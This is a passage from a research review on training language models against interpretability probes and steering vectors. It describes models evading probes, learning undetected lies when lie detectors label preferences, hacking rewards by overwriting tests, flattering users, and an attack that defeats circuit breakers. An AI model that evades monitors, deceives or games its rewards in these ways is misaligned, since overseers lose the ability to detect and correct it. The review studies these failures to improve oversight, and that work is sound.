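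This agrees with the September result for frozen probes, and the conditions were even less favourable. The main loss kept rewarding the model for predicting toxic comments, whereas nothing in the September training rewarded harmful answers. Every training comment was toxic, so a uniform shift of the activations could lower the penalty without raising the main loss. Wehner and Fritz suspect something like this happened, with all the scores falling while their order stayed the same. The penalty also used activations averaged over a whole batch of comments, although the probe was trained on averages over single responses. This may have weakened the signal further.

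The AUROCs are consistent with this, although the differences are small. When the model was trained against a single probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than after fine-tuning without a penalty. The AUROC of the held-out probes was 0.010 lower, and that of the refitted probes was 0.015 higher. If the model evaded any probes, it mainly evaded the one it was trained against.

The preference arm worked much better, lowering toxicity by more than a third while the probes remained accurate. The probe scored only the untrained model's responses, once, before training began. During training, the loss did not depend on the probe's reading of the model's activations, so changing them to evade the probe would not have lowered the loss.

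Surprisingly, training on pairs picked by the text classifier damaged the probes more than training on pairs picked by a probe. Wehner and Fritz propose that training on probe-picked pairs favors preserving the features that the probe uses. This explanation is doubtful, because in both cases the model is trained only on the pairs of texts, not on the scores used to pick them.

There are more mundane explanations. The text classifier also graded the final responses, so the model trained on its choices had learned to avoid what the grader detects. The toxic responses that remained may have been borderline cases, which are harder for any probe to classify. This model also produced the fewest toxic responses. If the new probes were again trained on 500 responses, they would have had about 55 toxic examples from this model and about 75 from the one trained with ten probes. Because the classifier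 was also the grader, the lower toxicity rate of the model trained on its choices slightly overstates the improvement.

Wehner and Fritz did only one training run per condition, which they acknowledge as a limitation, along with the small model and noisy measurements. They also say they can't tell whether preference training removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped the model from expressing it.

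Their ten probes were fitted to the same model for the same purpose, yet their average cosine similarity was only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. In the September experiment, the refitted harmfulness probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, which the researchers take as a sign that the representation moved. The frozen probe's failure supports this interpretation, but the angle alone is weak evidence of how far the model's encoding moved, because accurate probes can point in very different directions.

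### Does repeated refitting leave a model that cannot be probed?

The September training was effective because it updated the probe, which some researchers regard as the most dangerous part. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 statement of the general worry: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." An auditor can fit a new probe if a frozen one fails, but training that defeats every new probe in turn may leave nothing for another probe to detect.

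In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda predicted that after training against a frozen probe, researchers could probably fit a new one that works. Nanda thought that refitting the probe regularly, for instance every 100 steps, was likely to make the model's representations hard to probe at all, because it puts pressure on the property of being probeable. Unfortunately, Nanda wrote, refitting would probably also make the training more effective. Nanda presented these views as intuitions that needed testing.

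The concern has an old precedent. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which was inferred from location and dialect. During training, a second network, the adversary, learned to detect race from the first network's activations, while the first learned to defeat it. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where 50% is chance. But a new classifier of the same design, fitted afterwards, reached 56.0% on the data it was fitted to and 59.7% on unseen tweets. When the first network was trained without an adversary, such a classifier reached 64.5%.

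The continuously updated adversary thus no longer detected information that a newly trained classifier could still find. Restarting the adversary periodically didn't help more than other adjustments. The training did not fully erase race from the activations, which is mildly good news for an auditor, because even training designed to make a property undecodable left some of it decodable. But it still removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over chance, which is the kind of damage that Nanda had in mind.

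The September experiment fitted fresh linear probes after each kind of training, so the kinds of training can be compared directly. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Fresh probe for harmfulness | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
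| Updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Fitted from scratch each step | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Nanda's predictions about frozen probes and effectiveness were both right here, but the predicted damage from refitting barely appeared. Training against 16 nonlinear probes lowered a fresh linear probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04, but most of that loss also occurred when the 16 probes were frozen, and refitting added at most 0.01. For dishonesty, fresh probes lost at most 0.01. Ravulapalli and Chadha's refitted probe lost more, though in accuracy rather than AUROC, when a model was trained only on a coding reward.

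There was one sign of the problem Nanda described. Harmfulness became harder to decode in some of the later layers, even with new probes fitted from scratch at every step, and a table of best layers can't show this decline.

The form of the penalty probably explains why so little was lost. Elazar and Goldberg's network lowered its loss by making the two groups of authors indistinguishable to the adversary. The penalty on the September models didn't reward this, because it depended only on which side of the probe their own answers fell. A model can satisfy it by writing harmless text while still distinguishing harmful text. Refitting a probe puts pressure on decodability only to the extent that disguising answers is easier for the model than changing them.

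That was an easy solution for these models because nothing rewarded harmful answers. It would be harder for a model whose task rewards the unwanted behaviour. This was the case in Fel and colleagues' simulated network, where frequent refitting only hid the feature from linear probes. Nanda similarly argues that gradient descent usually finds the easiest way to lower the loss, so an intervention has to be robust only if the desired behaviour makes the model do worse at its task.

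The September runs were also short, lasting at most 50 steps, although the researchers refitted the probes far more often than every 100 steps. The penalty also vanishes once the scores are safely low. Nanda's claim was about what would eventually happen if the cycle continued. These results weaken the view that refitting quickly ruins a model for later probing, but they are little evidence about what would happen over thousands of refits.

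Probes that still work after this training can flag harmful text, but they don't show what the model is inclined to write. The Llama model trained against a single frozen probe was still harmful (0.53), and the one trained against an updated probe was much less so (0.22), but a fresh linear probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on each. An auditor who saw only the AUROCs couldn't tell the two models apart, as with the models that learned to bluff.

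The case for keeping some tools out of training rests on this second use. If researchers train against every probe they have, they need some other way to check whether a low score is accurate. Nanda answers that interpretability includes several tools, so damage to linear probes might leave other methods intact. In a comment on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a reader suggests limiting the damage by sending the gradient only to the weights responsible for a model's desires, not to those responsible for its beliefs, but admits that such a division may not exist. The September training did nearly the reverse for harmfulness, since the probe's gradient reached only the layers that produce the activations the probe reads.

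A more decisive test of Nanda's warning would train the model for thousands of steps, reward it for the behaviour that the probe penalises, and compare frozen with refitted probes throughout. It would also need nonlinear probes fitted to the model's own answers after training, and a measure of behaviour that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

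## Experiments that use a probe's score as a reward or a label

A trainer can also use a probe's score without sending gradients through the probe. The score can be a reward for text the model has written, or a label marking one answer as better than another. As the policy-gradient calculation showed, the main risk is then that the model learns to write bad text that the probe scores as good, rather than to disguise its activations.

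### Filtering out flattery

An early version of the idea changed no weights at all. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's preferences to score answers. Since people tend to like agreement, a reward model may favour flattery. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a sycophancy probe to the reward model's own activations, using about 400 labelled examples, and subtracted the probe's output S from the reward R:

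new reward = R − λ·S.

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward. A chatbot then wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they kept the highest-scoring comment.

The experiment measured sycophancy by telling the chatbot that the user liked or disliked the poem and having GPT-4 judge how much this changed the tone of the comments. Choosing among more comments made the result more sycophantic with the original reward but less sycophantic with the penalty.

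The experiment didn't change the chatbot, so it shows that a probe can pick out less flattering text, but not that a model can learn to stop flattering. It was also a weak test of the probe, because choosing the best of 32 comments mostly exploits errors that are already fairly common, while training can make a rare error common.

### How probes graded a model's corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and trained a model's weights to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks. Their model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and law, and each answer contained about 64 checkable claims.

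A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about 5 million claims from such answers, checked them by searching the web, and labeled 23% of them false. Prasad and colleagues used these labels, along with Gemini's grades for Gemma's attempts at correction, to fit four probes to Gemma's activations. One probe finds claims, one estimates whether a claim is false, one grades corrections and one grades retractions.

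Training then repeated five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The probes find the claims in the copy's activations and flag those with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false.
3. In a separate context, the model learns that a grader has questioned one of the claims. It writes 32 responses, each of which stands by the claim, corrects it or retracts it.
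4. The frozen copy reads the responses, and a probe estimates the chance that each correction or retraction is sound.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring responses more likely.

The frozen copy also judged in words whether each response was readable and specific. Unreadable responses earned −0.2 and vague ones earned nothing. A good correction could earn up to 0.95. Admitting doubt is easier than finding the right answer, so the researchers made retractions less valuable. If q is the probe's estimate for a retraction, the reward was

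0.65 · (q − λ), with the part in brackets kept between 0.1 and 0.95.

After each step, λ changed by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). If the model retracted more than 40% of the time, λ rose and retracting became less rewarding. The model received no reward for standing by a claim, even a true one.

Since the probes read the frozen copy, changes in the trained model's own activations could not raise the reward.

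Computing the method's rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini and web search. The probes were also more useful than Gemma's own grades for choosing among attempts to deal with a flagged claim. When the untrained model made 256 attempts per claim, the attempts that the probes helped to select resolved about 35% of the false claims, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the same attempts out of ten.

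### What makes up the 58% reduction

The main result is that the trained model, with the probes still running, left 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The probes scan each answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model drafts 32 responses, and the system inserts the best one into the answer before the model continues.

The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8 with nothing inserted, which accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points, and 9.6 with the responses inserted, which accounts for another 35. The responses also resolved 3.1 of those 9.6 false claims but wrongly changed or withdrew 0.9 true ones. That net gain of 2.2 accounts for the last 13 points and leaves the equivalent of 7.4 false claims per answer.

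The untrained model also improves when the probes interrupt it, so the 58% can't all come from training. The full results allow a comparison, in percentage points of the original number of false claims.

| Source of the reduction | Untrained model, one response per flagged claim | Trained model, one response | Trained model, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false claims by default | 0 | 10 | 10 |
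| Fewer false claims after inserted responses | 26 | 35 | 35 |
| Claims resolved by the responses, net | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 57 | 58 |

More than half of the total reduction in false claims therefore required no training. Training removed roughly another quarter of the original false claims, and drafting 32 responses instead of one reduced them only slightly further.

### How much of the model's disposition changed

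Only the 10 points remain with the probes off, so they are the best evidence of a changed disposition. The training graded only the model's responses to flagged claims in a separate context, never its original answers, so the reduction in false claims in ordinary answers carried over to a situation the training did not reward. This reduction appeared in all three training runs. It didn't come from making fewer claims overall, since the model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before.

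Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to fit the correction and retraction probes produced no such benefit. With the probes running, the total reduction was 39% for the fine-tuned model and 57% for reinforcement learning, though the researchers evaluated only one fine-tuned model.

The 35 points depend on text in the current answer. A model that has just corrected itself writes more carefully, but this effect disappears in the next conversation. The model made slightly fewer claims when the system inserted responses (59.1, down from 63.6), but the number of false claims fell much more.

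The resolved claims are harder to interpret. With one response per flagged claim, the untrained model resolved 21% of the false claims that the probes caught, and the trained model resolved 56%. This increase may reflect more than a greater willingness to admit mistakes, because the trained model also almost never stood by true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The untrained model had stood by them 29% to 44% of the time. A model with a better sense of its own uncertainty would have defended some of these claims. The trained model seems to have learned, in part, to abandon whatever a grader questions, as one would expect when defending a claim brings no reward.

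The habit does limited harm here because about 85% of the flags are correct, but it would do more harm with a worse probe. Even in these tests, about 3% of answers went badly off course. In one answer about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

Gemini's verdicts trained the probes, and Gemini also graded the final answers, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could affect both. Web search gives Gemini information that the probes lack, and the researchers checked samples by hand, but the grading is still not a fully independent test.

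### Side effects and the state of the probes

On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model's scores stayed within one point of the original's, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics result is not very informative, because the original Gemma scored 23% on one mathematics test in the researchers' evaluation but 84% in its developer's, so the researchers' set-up probably missed many correct answers. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the two models' answers seem similar in quality overall.

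Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's activations. The probes that flag false claims detected 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards. These probes only selected which claims to question, so training did not directly reward the model for evading them.

The harder case is the probes that supplied the reward. The researchers used them to choose the best of 32 responses, running them on either the frozen copy or the trained model. Either way, the chosen responses resolved about 55% of the false claims that the system caught. This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. A single response chosen without the probes already resolved 52%, so the probes could lose much of their accuracy before the result changed noticeably. A better test would measure the reward probes' AUROC on the trained model's responses, as other researchers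 did after training by gradients.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might eventually make it easier to fool the probes than to improve the answers.

### Lie detectors that help to label answers

In *Features as Rewards*, a false claim did not in itself earn the model any reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, in which the model is rewarded for lies that go unnoticed. They imagined a company that can afford careful reviewers for only a few answers. Its cheaper reviewers prefer a pleasing lie to an unwelcome truth, but a careful reviewer steps in when a lie detector flags an answer.

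They created 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the mistake and the deceptive answer denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts information in the conversation.

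The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of the conversations. The simulated reviewers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Between a truthful answer and an undetected lie, they chose the lie about 73% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices in two ways. With DPO, the model learned directly from the prepared pairs. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model wrote several answers of its own to each question. A reward model trained on the reviewers' choices scored these answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The results below come from 100 test questions per model.

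| Method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the trained model's answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The rewards alone don't explain the GRPO result. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie earns on average

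2 · (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

while the truth earns 1. Lying indiscriminately therefore pays only if t is below one third. The GRPO models became deceptive at much higher values of t, so they must have learned to favour lies of the kind that the detector misses. The detector used in training did indeed rarely catch them.

The detector read the original model's activations, as in *Features as Rewards*, so the models can only have evaded it through the text they wrote.

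The DPO models may have been worse at deception rather than more inclined to be honest. By Cundy and Gleave's figures, the simulated reviewers should prefer the lie in about 17% of pairs when the detector catches 82% of lies, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. It seems to have copied the reviewers' average preference. Since it learned from prepared answers, it could not try out lies and discover which ones worked. This may also help explain why preference training did better than a gradient penalty in Wehner and Fritz's experiment on toxicity.

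Deception also depended on the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, again weighted by β. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of the GRPO model's answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. The penalty helped because the starting model was honest, and it would preserve deception just as well if the starting model were deceptive.

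After GRPO had produced a deceptive model, many of its lies still scored higher on the detector than truthful answers did, but below the cutoff used in training. A lower cutoff would have caught more of these lies but caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on prepared answers, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in labelling. They tested one dataset with simulated reviewers, so the thresholds may not hold elsewhere. They found no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Giving GRPO a more accurate reward model generally produced more deception, probably because the model being trained got better information about which lies would succeed.

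### Penalties for cheating on tests

A model *hacks its reward* when it exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Steering RL Training* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which Qwen3-4B solved programming problems but could overwrite the tests that graded its solutions. When trained without countermeasures, the model hacked its reward on about 79% of the test problems.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a linear probe flagged an answer as cheating. The model did not learn to cheat in any of the three training runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. When a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time replaced the probe, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting a precursor of cheating, such as an intention.

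Three runs is a small sample, and a later paper on the benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, stressed how much results vary between runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. This time, in most runs with a simple probe penalty, the model still learned to cheat.

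The probes probably account for part of the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this kind of cheating, whereas the simple probe in 2026 was trained on related material outside the coding task. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to cheating from the task itself, it suppressed the behaviour again. Such a probe is useful to a developer who already knows what the cheating looks like, but less useful for catching a kind of cheating that nobody has seen.

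They also compared real monitors with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

Unlike Prasad and colleagues, Wong and colleagues compared probe scores for the original and trained models on identical text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simple probe scored the trained model's activations 0.24 lower than the original model's. The probe fitted to the task scored them 0.32 lower in runs that presented the problems in a new order, even though cheating remained suppressed. Training can therefore improve behaviour while weakening the monitor.

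Some drift of this kind also occurs when a model learns to cheat with no probe in the reward, so the lower scores don't prove concealment. A model rewarded for overwriting tests may come to represent this as an acceptable way to solve the problem. A deception probe would then give a lower score because the model's representation had changed, but someone relying on the probe could still miss the cheating.

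Wong and colleagues applied their findings to two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* states that better monitors cut the share of runs with reward hacking from 70–100% to zero. The more cautious November version states that some interventions reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

### When the honest answer is easier to learn

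These experiments are consistent with the idea that training on a probe's score improves behaviour when the desired behaviour is easier to learn than how to evade the probe. How easy each is to learn depends on how often the model gives that kind of answer when training starts, how much reward it gets, and how far the model has to change.

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard result makes this more exact. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes the answer y, and R(y) is the reward, the best possible trained model writes y with a probability proportional to

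π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives honest answers 99% of the time and undetected lies 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 2 for an undetected lie, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. The optimal model then lies 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. If undetected lies earned less than honest answers, training would make them rarer at either value of β. Real training uses an imperfect reward model and stops before it reaches the optimum, so these numbers only illustrate how strongly β matters.

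In *Features as Rewards*, the model always had an easy and acceptable answer, because it could withdraw a claim without knowing the truth. Cundy and Gleave made undetected lies rarer with a better detector, or penalised them more heavily with a larger β. Wong and colleagues found that including easier programming problems reduced cheating, with or without a monitor, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. When researchers reward a model for the behaviour that a probe detects, some models learn to evade the probe, as the condition also predicts.

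The condition is of little use if people decide which behaviour was easier only after training. Developers could estimate this beforehand by sampling answers from the starting model, counting the good answers and the undetected bad ones, and comparing their rewards. But a sample of a few thousand answers might miss a rare error that would appear during training, which for Prasad and colleagues' model involved about 12 million responses.

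### The dispute over the "most forbidden technique"

Mowshowitz objects that developers should train on a model's final outputs and never on the tools they use to inspect how it produced them. Those tools are most valuable when the outputs look fine but the model is misbehaving. If the condition fails and training teaches the model to satisfy the tools as well, developers may lose their warning when they most need it.

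Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has proposed a narrower rule that developers should keep some measure of alignment out of training and avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. They could then train on some internal signals if they held out a sufficiently different test. The rule would also prohibit a company from training on every behavioural test it had, even if the company never examined the model's internals.

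The rule depends on what counts as similar. Two probes might share flaws in their training examples, or they might make different mistakes at first and then lose accuracy together as training changes the model. Developers need to test for both problems. A held-out measure can also gradually become a target if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes.

Nanda argues for this research by pointing out that all training uses an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Rewarding good-looking outputs can also teach a model to look good without being good, yet hardly anyone proposes to ban it. Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat internal signals differently and wants experiments to measure how much damage training on them does. Internal signals might also help with goals that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or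 only because it believed it was being watched.

Ordinary practice is also closer to the forbidden technique than it may seem. A typical reward model is a network that processes a text, followed by a linear layer that turns the network's last activations into a score. A probe on a frozen copy works in much the same way, although it usually uses activations from an earlier layer. On this view, Prasad and colleagues' method is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than to backpropagating a probe's score through the model being trained.

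Some critics reply that auditors need a detector held out from training. If a model's outputs have been trained to look good, an auditor can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If the activations have been trained on too, the auditor may have nothing left to check. Benson, writing on the forum LessWrong, similarly worries that training pressure in Goodfire's work will degrade the interpretability tools themselves.

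Nanda and these critics also disagree about how soon companies might use such methods. Nanda thinks the engineering would be awkward enough to deter developers of the most advanced models unless the gains were large. Critics answer that an engineer could add a probe's score to a reward in only a few days. They expect companies to adopt whatever improves their products unless somebody proves that it causes concealment, and they think companies should instead have to show that it doesn't. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily run experiments that would expose such a problem.

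Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simply backpropagating through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. Goodfire instead proposes "not fighting backprop", which means guiding what a model learns from its data rather than blocking something the data keeps reinforcing. It cites the hallucination experiment, which used a frozen copy, as an early example.

Goodfire also proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute because they run constantly. The testing tools could be slow and thorough, since a developer needs them only before releasing a model. Goodfire admits that this proposal is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models store information might fail together.

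Hallucinations are an unusually favourable case for all of these proposals. Anyone can check a date or a court ruling against outside records, so developers can still detect hallucinations if training damages the probe. They have no such check for deceptive intent, so a developer who trains on a probe for it has much more reason to follow Kokotajlo's rule, but will find it much harder to show that the measure kept out of training is accurate.

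## Experiments that train with steering vectors

Training against a probe rewards any activations that score well, so it may produce ones that don't correspond to the intended state. With a steering vector, researchers can instead change the activations directly during training while the weights adjust.

Researchers have trained models with steering vectors in three ways. In *activation matching*, they train the weights to reproduce the activations of a steered model. In *preventative steering*, they add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In *concept ablation*, they delete the unwanted direction during fine-tuning but not afterwards. In the table, h is the activation, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, and v is a steering vector. The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one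 another.

| Method | During fine-tuning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Minimise ‖h − (h₀ + αv)‖² | Nothing, because the weights now produce the shift |
| Preventative steering | Replace h with h + εv | Stop adding v |
| Concept ablation | Replace h with h − QQᵀh | Stop deleting the directions |

### Matching the activations of a steered model

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues proposed low-rank representation adaptation, an early form of activation matching. The method trains a small set of added weights to shift the model's activations by a contrast vector, such as the difference between activations under opposite instructions. They cautioned that a direction good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

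Activation matching is harder to evade than a probe penalty, because the squared distance penalizes errors in every direction, including those a linear probe ignores. The distance is zero only when the activation equals the target. The original state could still persist at another layer or token, and the target could be wrong.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, used activation matching to make models admit when they don't know an answer. CASAL stands for contrastive activation steering for amortized learning, where "amortized" means that the model pays the cost of steering once, in training, rather than in every conversation. The method has four steps:

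1. The model answers each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right, and as unknown if at least seven are wrong.
2. The researchers record the activation a at the last token of each question, at one layer. They subtract the average for known questions from the average for unknown ones to get v.
3. They set the target to a + αv for each unknown question and a − αv for each known one.
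4. They train part of that one layer to hit these targets, with no other loss.

Training leaves the later layers unchanged, so they should respond to the trained shift much as they do to ordinary steering. The table gives results for a text model on two sets of trivia questions and for a vision-language model on two sets of questions about pictures. The text model's test questions came from a different source or group than its training questions.

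| Questions | Unknown questions it tried to answer | Known questions it refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| Dishes (pictures) | 72.4% → 33.3% | 13.9% → 25.4% | 76.7% → 90.4% |
| Landmarks (pictures) | 75.8% → 31.3% | 3.6% → 3.1% | 90.8% → 99% |

Guessing fell much more than refusals of known questions rose, so the models did not simply learn to refuse everything. But the text model's accuracy on known questions fell by six or seven points, a larger drop than the paper's description of preserved performance suggests. Its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and scientific reasoning stayed within half a point of the original model's.

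Conventional training methods reduced guessing on the text questions about as much as CASAL did. CASAL's main advantage was that it needed only 640 examples to match what they achieved with 12,800.

Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on a separate dataset, EntityQA, where they report that guessing fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The 50.7% is doubtful because the paper lists the same guessing rate and accuracy for the untrained model on EntityQA as on the TriviaQA web questions, and another of its tables lists a different EntityQA accuracy. The 11.7% is still lower than the 23.1% guessing rate after ordinary fine-tuning.

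The activations for known and unknown questions also moved further apart during training, and this separation closely tracked the fall in guessing. It is not independent evidence of a better sense of what the model knows, because the targets require it. If d is the original difference between the two groups' averages, the difference between the averages of their targets is

d + 2αd = (1 + 2α)d.

The model's behaviour on new questions is better evidence. It suggests that the model's disposition has changed, but only narrowly, so that it is less inclined to guess when asked a short factual question. Yang and colleagues did not test long answers or reasoning models. It is also unclear whether the change would survive further training, which removed most of the benefit from the Llama models trained against harmfulness probes.

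### Circuit breakers: moving away without a destination

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) took a different approach, which was to push activations away from a harmful state without choosing where they should go. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and the original one. A second term, ‖h − h₀‖, keeps the activations on ordinary text and on refusals close to the original.

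The first term is zero for any activation at right angles to the original one, so the training specifies what the model should stop representing but not what it should do instead. Training models against harmfulness probes had a similar limitation.

The researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for Llama 3 8B and confirmed that the trained model's activations turned away from the original model's. The activations also often became much larger, although the first term depends only on the angle between the two models' activations. When the researchers left refusals out of the second term, the model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability.

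The protection from circuit breakers was weaker than it first appeared. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an attack that alters the vectors representing the input tokens, and the attack then succeeded every time. Schwinn acknowledges that this does not show that an ordinary user, who can only type text, could do the same. Circuit breakers had shifted the activations that usually lead to harmful answers, but the attack's success shows that the models were still able to produce them.

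### Adding a trait in order to prevent it

Preventative steering comes from work on *persona vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". To limit how "evil" a model becomes when it trains on evil text, preventative steering adds the "evil" vector during training. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it.

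Suppose the activation's component along the persona vector starts at 2, and the model predicts the training text best when that component is 8. Training then adjusts the weights to produce 8 minus whatever the researchers add.

| Added during training | What the weights supply after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 10 | −2 |
| −6 | 14 |

Adding the steering vector during training at a strength of 6 leaves the model's level of the trait unchanged. At a strength of 10, training changes the weights to offset the vector, and the model ends with less of the trait than it had at first. Subtracting the vector during training has the opposite effect and increases the trait, because the weights change to compensate for the subtraction.

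Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers with and without a steering vector. Another model then rated how evil its replies to new questions were, from 0 to 100. With moderately evil training data, the rating was 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it. With extremely evil data, it was 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

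Steering during training could also reduce a trait the model already had. When a very evil model received further evil training, adding the vector lowered its final rating by 61 points compared with the same training without the vector. This is stronger evidence of a changed disposition than prevention is, because the model lost a tendency it already had.

The persona vector was a poor measure of how evil the models had become. Grant and colleagues measured each model's activations along the vector after training, with no steering vector added, and compared them with the original model's. They also trained models by *inoculation prompting*, which adds instructions to show the trait to the training prompts and omits them after training.

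| Training on extremely evil data | Change along the "evil" vector | Rating for evil |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The last two models were about equally evil, but their readouts had moved in opposite directions. The model trained with preventative steering was considerably more evil than the original, whose rating was close to zero, but an auditor who used the persona vector as a frozen probe would conclude that it was less evil. Training had moved the readout past its starting point without fully preventing the change in behaviour.

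Grant and colleagues found further evidence that the trait does not depend on this direction alone when they edited the gradient. When they forced the gradient's component along the vector to push away from evil, the rating after one pass through the data was 0.5, compared with 90.0 without the edit. But when they only removed that component, the rating still reached 89.6, so the model could learn the trait without direct pressure along the vector.

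### What preventative steering costs

Researchers have also used preventative steering against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one kind of harmful material, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of such material, with and without an "evil" vector (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They counted harmful answers to general questions and to new questions on the same subject as the training data.

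| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same subject, no steering | Same subject, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut harmful answers to general questions by an average of 96.6%, and the answers became more coherent. These questions were unrelated to the training data, so this is good evidence that steering prevented a broad disposition and not just a way of answering one kind of question.

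The last two columns show that steering also stopped the models from learning part of what the data taught. Here that part was harmful advice, but steering can also block harmless lessons. Grant and colleagues wrote their evil training answers entirely in capital letters. Without steering, the model learned to write 99% of its text in capitals, compared with only 51% at their usual steering strength. Stronger steering removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

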